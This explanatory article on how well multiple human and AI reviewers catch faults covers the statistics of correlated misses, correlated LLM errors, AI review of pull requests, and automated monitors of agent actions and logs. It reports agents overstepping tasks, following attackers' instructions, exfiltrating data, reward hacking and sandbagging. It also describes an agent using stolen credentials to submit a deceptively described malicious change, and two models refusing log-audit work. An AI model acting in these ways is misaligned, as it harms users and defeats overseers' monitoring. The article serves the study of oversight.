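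The 64% estimate is too optimistic when some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are obscure and half are plain, and a reviewer misses each obscure fault with probability 0.9 and each plain one with probability 0.3. One reviewer still catches 40% on average. But two reviewers both miss 81% of the obscure faults (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of the plain ones (0.3 × 0.3), or 45% of all faults, so together they catch 55%.

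| Reviewers | Catch rate if all faults are equally hard | Catch rate if half are obscure and half plain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% |

The reviewers in this example don't talk to each other and needn't have anything in common. After the first review, most of the remaining faults are obscure, so the second reviewer catches only 25% of them.

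The general rule comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer goes by the majority of the results. For each input, they defined θ as the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. In a review, θ is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular fault. Two reviewers picked at random both miss that fault with probability θ², and averaging over all faults gives

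P(both miss) = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the mean of θ is 0.6. Both values of θ are 0.3 away from it, so the variance is 0.09, and 0.6² + 0.09 = 0.45. A variance can't be negative, so two reviewers from the same pool never do better on average than the simple formula predicts, and they match it only if every fault is equally hard.

Two reviewers of different kinds can catch more faults than the formula predicts. If the second reviewer in the example found the obscure faults easy and the plain ones hard, the pair would miss 27% of each group (0.9 × 0.3) and catch 73% overall. The covariance between the two reviewers' values of θ replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. At Bosch, pairing a code analyst with a tester may have helped for this reason.

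Real faults can differ in difficulty as much as those in the example. Without a comment to remind them, 12% of Spadini and colleagues' participants found the missing check and 82% found the unrelated fault. The average is 47%, so the simple formula predicts that two such developers would together find 72% of the faults. Calculating the pair's chance for each fault separately and then averaging gives 60%.

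The gap between the formula's prediction and the actual result is larger when one model reads the same programs repeatedly. In Dong's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, while the formula predicts 60%. Each reading started afresh, so the shortfall must arise because some programs are much harder for this model than others.

### Why many projects use two reviewers

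Open-source projects often have about two reviewers per change. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that MySQL and Mozilla required two reviewers for each change, even from their most trusted developers. It also cites a study of Linux in which an average of 2.35 people responded to each review.

Rigby and colleagues cite three earlier papers to support the view that two reviewers do as well as a larger group. One is by Porter and colleagues, whose trial at Lucent included only 13 inspections with four reviewers. The custom of using two reviewers is also weak evidence that a third would find nothing. In the table above, the second reviewer adds 15 percentage points and the third adds 7, so a project short of volunteers might sensibly stop at two even though a third would help.

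If the total number of hours is fixed, adding people leaves less time for each. The result can still be better, as it was with the hurried testers in Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment. Their paper, *More Testers*, describes testing, like reviewing, as a task in which extra people help up to a limit.

According to Mäntylä's summary of *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, the best number of people depends on the hours available and on how the chance of finding each defect grows with time. For example, if a fault takes three hours to understand, ten people who read for one hour each may all miss it, while one person with ten hours might find it.

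### Programs written separately

People who work separately may still make related mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Without conferring, each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

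Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, judging by the published test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and their programmers named similar parts as the most difficult. They also suggested that testing may remove individual slips more easily than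 common misunderstandings.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

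A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is weaker support for combining agents than it seems, because more than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 tests.

In both experiments, people or agents wrote programs rather than reviewing them. But reviewers have to understand the same difficult parts of a task, so they may well share the author's misunderstandings and each other's.

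### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can indicate how many faults remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so we might guess that the second reviewer finds half of all faults. If those 15 are half, there are 30 in total. Together the two found 25, which leaves about 5. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* faults and share *m*, then

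estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

A large overlap thus suggests that few faults remain, but it can also occur because both reviewers found the plain faults and missed the obscure ones. Suppose the code in the earlier example has 100 faults, and each reviewer finds about 40. They share about 25, nearly all of them plain. The estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 25 = 64. The pair found 55 different faults, so the estimate suggests that 9 remain, but 45 actually do.

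The study of instruction files by Yang and colleagues allows a check of overlap estimates against a longer list, of 1,912 human concerns. OpenCode recovered 75 of them, Claude Code 62 and Codex 25. Together the tools recovered 132 different concerns, but all three recovered only 3 of these. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tools miss largely different concerns. But the counts imply 33 overlaps between pairs of tools, about eight times as many as chance would produce. An overlap estimate based on all three pairs would put the total at about 245 concerns, roughly an eighth of the 1,912 on the list.

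The estimate can also be too high when two reviewers specialise in different kinds of fault, because they will share few findings even if they have found most of the faults between them. For two reviewers from the same pool, it is safer to treat the estimate as a rough minimum. A small overlap is then a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few faults remain.

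### Four AI tools on the same code

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of Claude Code, Devin, PR-Agent and Codex on c-CRAB, a benchmark that turns human review comments into tests. Individually, the tools passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the 234 tests. Together they passed 97, or 41.5%, counting a test as passed if any tool passed it. If each tool's passes had been independent of the others', they would together have passed 69%.

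Claude Code alone passed 75 tests and failed 159. Between them, the other three tools passed 22 of those 159, or 14%, whereas independent tools would have passed about 54%. The three tools also left 2,192 comments, in addition to Claude Code's 1,336. Many of those comments may have been useful for other reasons, but someone would have to read them.

Differences in difficulty among the tests could produce the gap on their own, without any effect from similar training. Suppose current tools can pass only 43% of the tests, and each tool independently passes 58% of those. One tool would then pass 25% of all the tests, which is the four tools' average, and the four together would pass 42%.

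Some of the tests were probably impossible for these tools to pass. The tools did best on faults in how the code worked and worst on documentation and design, which often depend on a project's own conventions. The benchmark's strict rule about repairs explains some failures. The tools may also have shared blind spots, and different products can run on the same underlying model. The combined score can't separate these explanations.

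Researchers could learn more by running each tool twice. If two runs of the same tool together found as many faults as one run each of two different but equally good tools, the second tool would add little beyond another attempt.

Another run or another product does not help when all the reviewers lack the information needed to see a fault, as with the billing template in the deletion plan.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

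The largest comparisons of models' mistakes use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

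After the researchers accounted for accuracy and other known features, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Choosing a second reviewer from another company may therefore help less than people expect. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

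similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike. Scores rose strongly with accuracy. They were only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend.

Errors in the tests may explain some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its comparison got 160 of about 12,000 questions wrong. In some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. If the answer key is wrong, good models can all give the right answer and appear to share a mistake. As models improve, such questions would make up a growing share of their apparent errors, which could exaggerate the trend towards similar mistakes.

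Multiple-choice results are also an imperfect guide to reviewing. Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models chose the same wrong answer, not whether they got the same questions wrong. For reviewers, overlap in what they miss matters more, because a fault gets through if both fail to mention it, even for different reasons. The results still give reason to doubt that switching to stronger models will make a pair of reviewers more independent, though a stronger pair may catch more faults in total.

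Evidence from programming is closer to the task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Using five solutions instead of one raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. Overall, votes of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

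A reviewer can also be too lenient when it is similar to the author. Goel and colleagues had models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One of the larger Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges tended to favour models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen when a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. A company might assign the review to a different model because models can be lenient towards their own work, but a model similar to the author may be little better.

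### Combining the reviewers' verdicts

The combined catch rates in this section count a fault as caught if at least one reviewer reports it. A team that acts on every objection also accumulates false alarms. The reviewer in the opening example wrongly stopped 20 of 990 harmless actions, and two such reviewers could together stop up to 40.

Requiring a majority reduces false alarms but can remove most of the benefit of extra reviewers. With half the faults obscure and half plain, three reviewers catch 62% if one objection is enough. If two of the three must object, they catch 41%, barely more than one reviewer alone. Most reviewers miss the obscure faults, so a reviewer who notices one is usually outvoted.

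*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar loss on legal questions. At least one of 15 models answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model (90.5%). With so many models, one will sometimes be right by luck, and on a legal question it may be hard to tell which one is right. A code reviewer's objection is often easier to check, because someone can write a test for the alleged bug. If the test confirms the bug, the team can act on the objection even when every other reviewer approved the code.

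## AI reviewers at work on pull requests and agent actions

AI reviewers have commented on hundreds of thousands of public pull requests, and coding tools use them to decide whether an agent may run a command. Many projects that adopted them now decide on changes faster, and one team at Anthropic merges far more code than before while reverting a smaller share of it. These field data don't show how many faults the AI reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many the code contained. OpenAI and Anthropic have published catch rates of 83% to 99% for agent actions already known to be dangerous.

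### AI reviews of AI-written code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched GitHub's public records from January 2024 to April 2026 for traces that AI products leave, such as a vendor's account name or a standard line in a description. They found 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents, and an AI had reviewed 248,641 (8.8%) of them. The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

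In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, and in 166,442 of those the product was Copilot. These counts are probably too low, because many agents leave no trace. The records don't show whether a person reviewed the same code, so we can't conclude that these projects had left code review to AI.

Products often review pull requests they wrote themselves, which could be a problem because models can be lenient towards code they have just written. The comment counts show no sign of leniency. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other agents. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own product's work, and Codex commented about equally on both. But the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and a few with many comments produced most of the gap. One product may also use several models, and competing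 products may use the same one, so a same-product review isn't necessarily a model reviewing its own code.

### Speed and quality in 207 projects

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026. All the projects had moved from human review to reviews that included language models, and later to reviews that included agents able to explore the project and run tools. The study compares each project with its own past, which controls for lasting differences between projects but not for other changes during those years.

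Review speed was measured as the number of days between opening a pull request and deciding on it, per thousand changed lines. Review quality was measured by counting six warning signs, known as review smells.

| Warning sign | When a pull request has it |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision took more than two days |
| Review buddies | The same reviewer looked at half or more of the author's pull requests |
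| Large changeset | More than 500 lines changed |
| Ping-pong | Reviewers asked for changes more than three times |
| Missing context | The description is empty or lacks a linked issue or background |
| Lack of review | Nobody except the author took part |

The projects fell into three groups. In the 46% that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines once agents took part. In the 32% that made little use of early language-model reviewers and then adopted agents quickly, review time fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. The share of pull requests with a warning sign did not change significantly in either group. The remaining 22% had used language models on nearly every pull request from early on. Their reviews did not become faster, and the share with a warning sign rose from 83.6% to 88.0%.

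That rise is weak evidence of worse reviewing, because it came mostly from "review buddies". An AI reviewer that a project runs on every pull request will look at more than half of each author's work. This could be a problem if the AI keeps missing the same kinds of fault, but the measure would rise even if the AI missed none. More than 80% of pull requests also had a warning sign before any AI took part, so having one can't mean much. None of the six warning signs measures whether reviewers found faults.

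The speed measure divides decision time by the number of changed lines, and dividing by size also caused problems in the Cisco study. A one-day decision counts as ten days per thousand lines for a 100-line change but one day for a 1,000-line change. In the two groups that sped up, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so the division may account for some of the improvement. Size is unlikely to explain all of it, because reviews that an agent started still had quicker decisions in both groups in a model that included the initial number of changed lines.

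People also did less of the visible work. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The comment doesn't show whether that person read the code closely or read only the summary.

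### Whether developers act on AI comments

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, examined 278,790 conversations that began with a reviewer's comment on particular lines of code. The conversations came from 300 projects and ran up to November 2025. On GitHub, a reviewer can attach a ready-made edit to a comment, and the researchers checked whether the merged code contained something close to it. The numbers of adopted edits below are calculated from the published totals and rates.

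| | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested edits | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Edits adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
| Suggested edits that concern defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Edits adopted | about 330 | about 5,500 |

Developers were more than three times as likely to adopt a suggested edit from a person as one from an AI reviewer, but they adopted about as many from each because the AI reviewers suggested far more. Among edits that fixed defects, developers adopted many more from AI reviewers. That comparison overstates the AI reviewers' advantage, because people often point out a defect without writing the fix. Only 21% of the conversations that people started contained a suggested edit, compared with 57% of those that AI reviewers started.

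A broader measure also counts comments without such an edit. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change without any exchange between a person and an AI. When AI reviewed human-written code, 24.5% of conversations led to a related change after the AI's opening comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that found a wider gap, with developers addressing 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments.

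These rates are closer to precision than to a catch rate, but they measure even precision imperfectly. Developers may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or accept a wrong one, especially from a senior colleague. The researchers also counted every suggestion in an unmerged pull request as rejected, even if the project abandoned the work for other reasons. Still, at an adoption rate of 17%, developers had to read about six suggested edits for each one they used. The AI edits they adopted also increased code size and complexity more than adopted human edits did.

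It is hard to find a better way than adoption to judge which comments are right. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, the speaker recalls that the company hired very experienced engineers to assess the comments, but they still found it difficult to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. OpenAI therefore tried the reviewer on real work, first in one team and then across the company, and it now reviews every pull request in the internal repositories.

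### More merges and fewer reverts at Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. A revert undoes a merged change, usually because something broke.

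The team has moved most of the reading of code changes to AI reviewers. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. After the author opens a pull request, more AI reviewers look for bugs and security problems, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides, based on the change's risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents.

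The result is encouraging, because a team that had stopped checking its code would expect more reverts. But it doesn't measure what the AI reviewers catch, because many other safeguards, or better models that wrote fewer bugs, could have lowered the share of reverts. The safeguards include automated tests on several platforms and another round of tests just before the merge. Anthropic's employees use new features before customers do, and customers then receive them gradually. The team also invested heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo.

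Some of the fall may also reflect how the team deals with bugs. Developers can switch off a faulty feature or repair it with a new change, and neither counts as a revert. If developers switched faulty features off more often over the summer, the share of reverts would fall even with the same number of bugs. Changes from September had also had less time to cause trouble when the article appeared in mid-October.

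The total number of reverts may even have risen. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%. Reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. The risk per change fell, but users would encounter slightly more faulty changes each month, so whether this is better depends on which matters more to them.

### Whether people should stop inspecting code

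The first argument for having agents inspect code is the amount of it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that agents soon produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. In Anthropic's main shared repository, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people reviewing for eight hours each.

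A rule that a person must approve everything could then give a false sense of safety, because people with too much to review may approve code they have not read. Osmani, Lunt and Wang conclude that asking whether a person read the code is less useful than asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. AI reviewers respond quickly. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the reviewer and the code came from different products, and 4.7 minutes when they came from the same one. Copilot, which is slower, dominates the second group, and many of its reviews lacked usable times.

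Chowdhury and colleagues conclude the opposite, that AI reviewers should assist people rather than replace them. They studied pull requests by coding agents where reviewers had left comments but no formal verdict.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |

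Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but the kind of reviewer may not be the cause. People may comment mainly on changes that interest them, so a pull request with only automated comments could be one nobody wanted. A lower merge rate could also be good, because a reviewer that finds more faults should stop more changes.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for many of the failures. Using keywords and a manual check, they found that in 60% of the 98 closed pull requests with only automated reviews, at most 30% of the comments raised a significant problem. But they did not measure the comments on merged pull requests, and if those were equally noisy, noise would not explain why projects closed the others. The most frequent reviewer was a conventional security scanner, which reviewed 36 of the 98 pull requests, so the result is not only about language models.

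Review also spreads knowledge, which is a better reason to keep people involved. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code tried to clarify what the change did or why. One reviewer, for example, asked why the author was removing a test credential. More than 95% of AI comments instead proposed improvements or reported defects. A project could replace human reviewers with AI, catch as many bugs as before and still end up with developers who don't understand their own code. The Claude Code team recognises building shared understanding as a separate purpose of review.

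Neither the reverts nor the merge rates show whether human inspection still prevents bugs. A large company could test this by having an AI review all low-risk changes and randomly choosing which ones a person also reads. If the company normally reverts 2% of such changes, about 3,800 in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% among those no person read. A repository with 30,000 changes a day would supply enough in less than a day, though the company would have to wait some weeks to see which were reverted.

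### Automatic review of agents' actions

In action review, companies have let AI replace people more completely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a separate agent approves or denies it.

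Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this works inside OpenAI with an example of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A user who had to approve everything outside the sandbox would have had 720 interruptions instead of 3. They caution that the proportions depend on the task and the settings.

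In this example, the approval rate is 99% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions. As with human approvals, neither figure shows the catch rate.

Both companies therefore test their reviewers on actions known to be dangerous. The table gives the results for OpenAI's Auto-review and for Anthropic's auto mode, which does a similar job in Claude Code.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Catch rate |
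|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task | 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent following an attacker's instructions | 99.3% |
| Auto-review | A harder set of whole sessions, where one denial counts as a catch | 96.1% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its task | 83% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 94.3% |
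| Auto mode | 1,053 commands planted among ordinary requests | 89% |

These results don't show which company has the better reviewer, because the tests differ and the companies ran them at different times. The lowest figure, a catch rate of 83% in 52 cases, is the only one from real incidents and also the least precise. The reviewer missed about nine cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, and these might be harder for the reviewer to catch too.

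Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees. At that rate, if 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous and auto mode caught 83% of them, only about one in six blocks would be correct. Wrong blocks do little harm if the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

The planted commands allow a direct comparison between auto mode and people, because the paid testers who refused 13.6% of the commands saw the same ones. Anthropic published how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from those counts.

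| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. A tester who clicks through requests in somebody else's project adds almost nothing to a reviewer like auto mode. An attentive owner of the files might add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

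Anthropic also had a model grade sessions of ordinary use from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for harm. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagging may also have worked better for one mode than for the other.

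### Reading agents' logs

An AI reviewer can also find out what an agent did by reading its log afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many were several million tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute needs roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens. METR therefore had agents using GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

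The investigators judged these agents much less reliable than human researchers. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

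The analysis was difficult to check because it ran to more than a thousand pages and the transcripts were hard to understand without a lot of context. METR expected that some errors remained. It thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models do this kind of work on logs that people had already labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to do it and then removed the instruction from the log. Two of Anthropic's models,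 Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs when given the study's prompt.

Catching more of the misbehaviour meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that these models are unsuitable when it is vital to find nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. A model with these error rates would flag 160 of them and 490 harmless logs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. But someone who knows the error rates can still work out the true share:

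share of bad logs = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%, which is correct. The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If we thought that rate was 4% when it was really 5%, we would get 3.3%. An error rate from one set of logs may not apply to another, so an investigator would have to check a sample of the new logs by hand.

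### How many planted faults a test needs

A company that wants to know its own reviewer's catch rate can plant faults and count the misses. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a reviewer with a small miss rate can be lucky. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, we can rule out any miss rate that would make the chance of a perfect score less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives the cutoff, which is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

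| Planted faults, all caught | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a reviewer catches all 300 planted faults in a test, its miss rate is probably no higher than 1%. With one miss, that limit rises to about 1.6%, and with three, to about 2.6%. The test must also include sound work, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

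The limit applies only to faults like those in the test. A reviewer might catch 300 commands that openly delete a database and still approve the deletion plan, where the harm depends on a wrong definition six steps earlier. To test for that, the company would need to plant faults whose parts lie far apart in plans of realistic length. A limit of 1% for each of five kinds of fault would require 300 tests of each kind, or 1,500 in total.

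The tests must also be different enough from each other. Suppose a company writes 10 dangerous plans and makes 30 versions of each by changing the file names. If the names don't affect whether the reviewer catches the danger, all 30 versions of a plan will give the same result. The company has then effectively run 10 tests, and a perfect score leaves a possible miss rate of about 26%. Asking the reviewer about the same plan 30 times has a similar problem, although it shows how consistent the answers are.

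A company could avoid using planted faults by having experts examine actions that the reviewer approved in ordinary use. But if 1 approved action in 1,000 is harmful, the experts would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single case would be a valuable model for new planted faults, but far too little data to estimate a catch rate.

Any result also applies only to the version of the reviewer that was tested. A new model or one changed sentence in its instructions can alter both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so the company would have to repeat the tests after each update. It should hold some tests back when improving the reviewer, because a reviewer adjusted until it passes 300 particular tests may do worse on 300 new ones.
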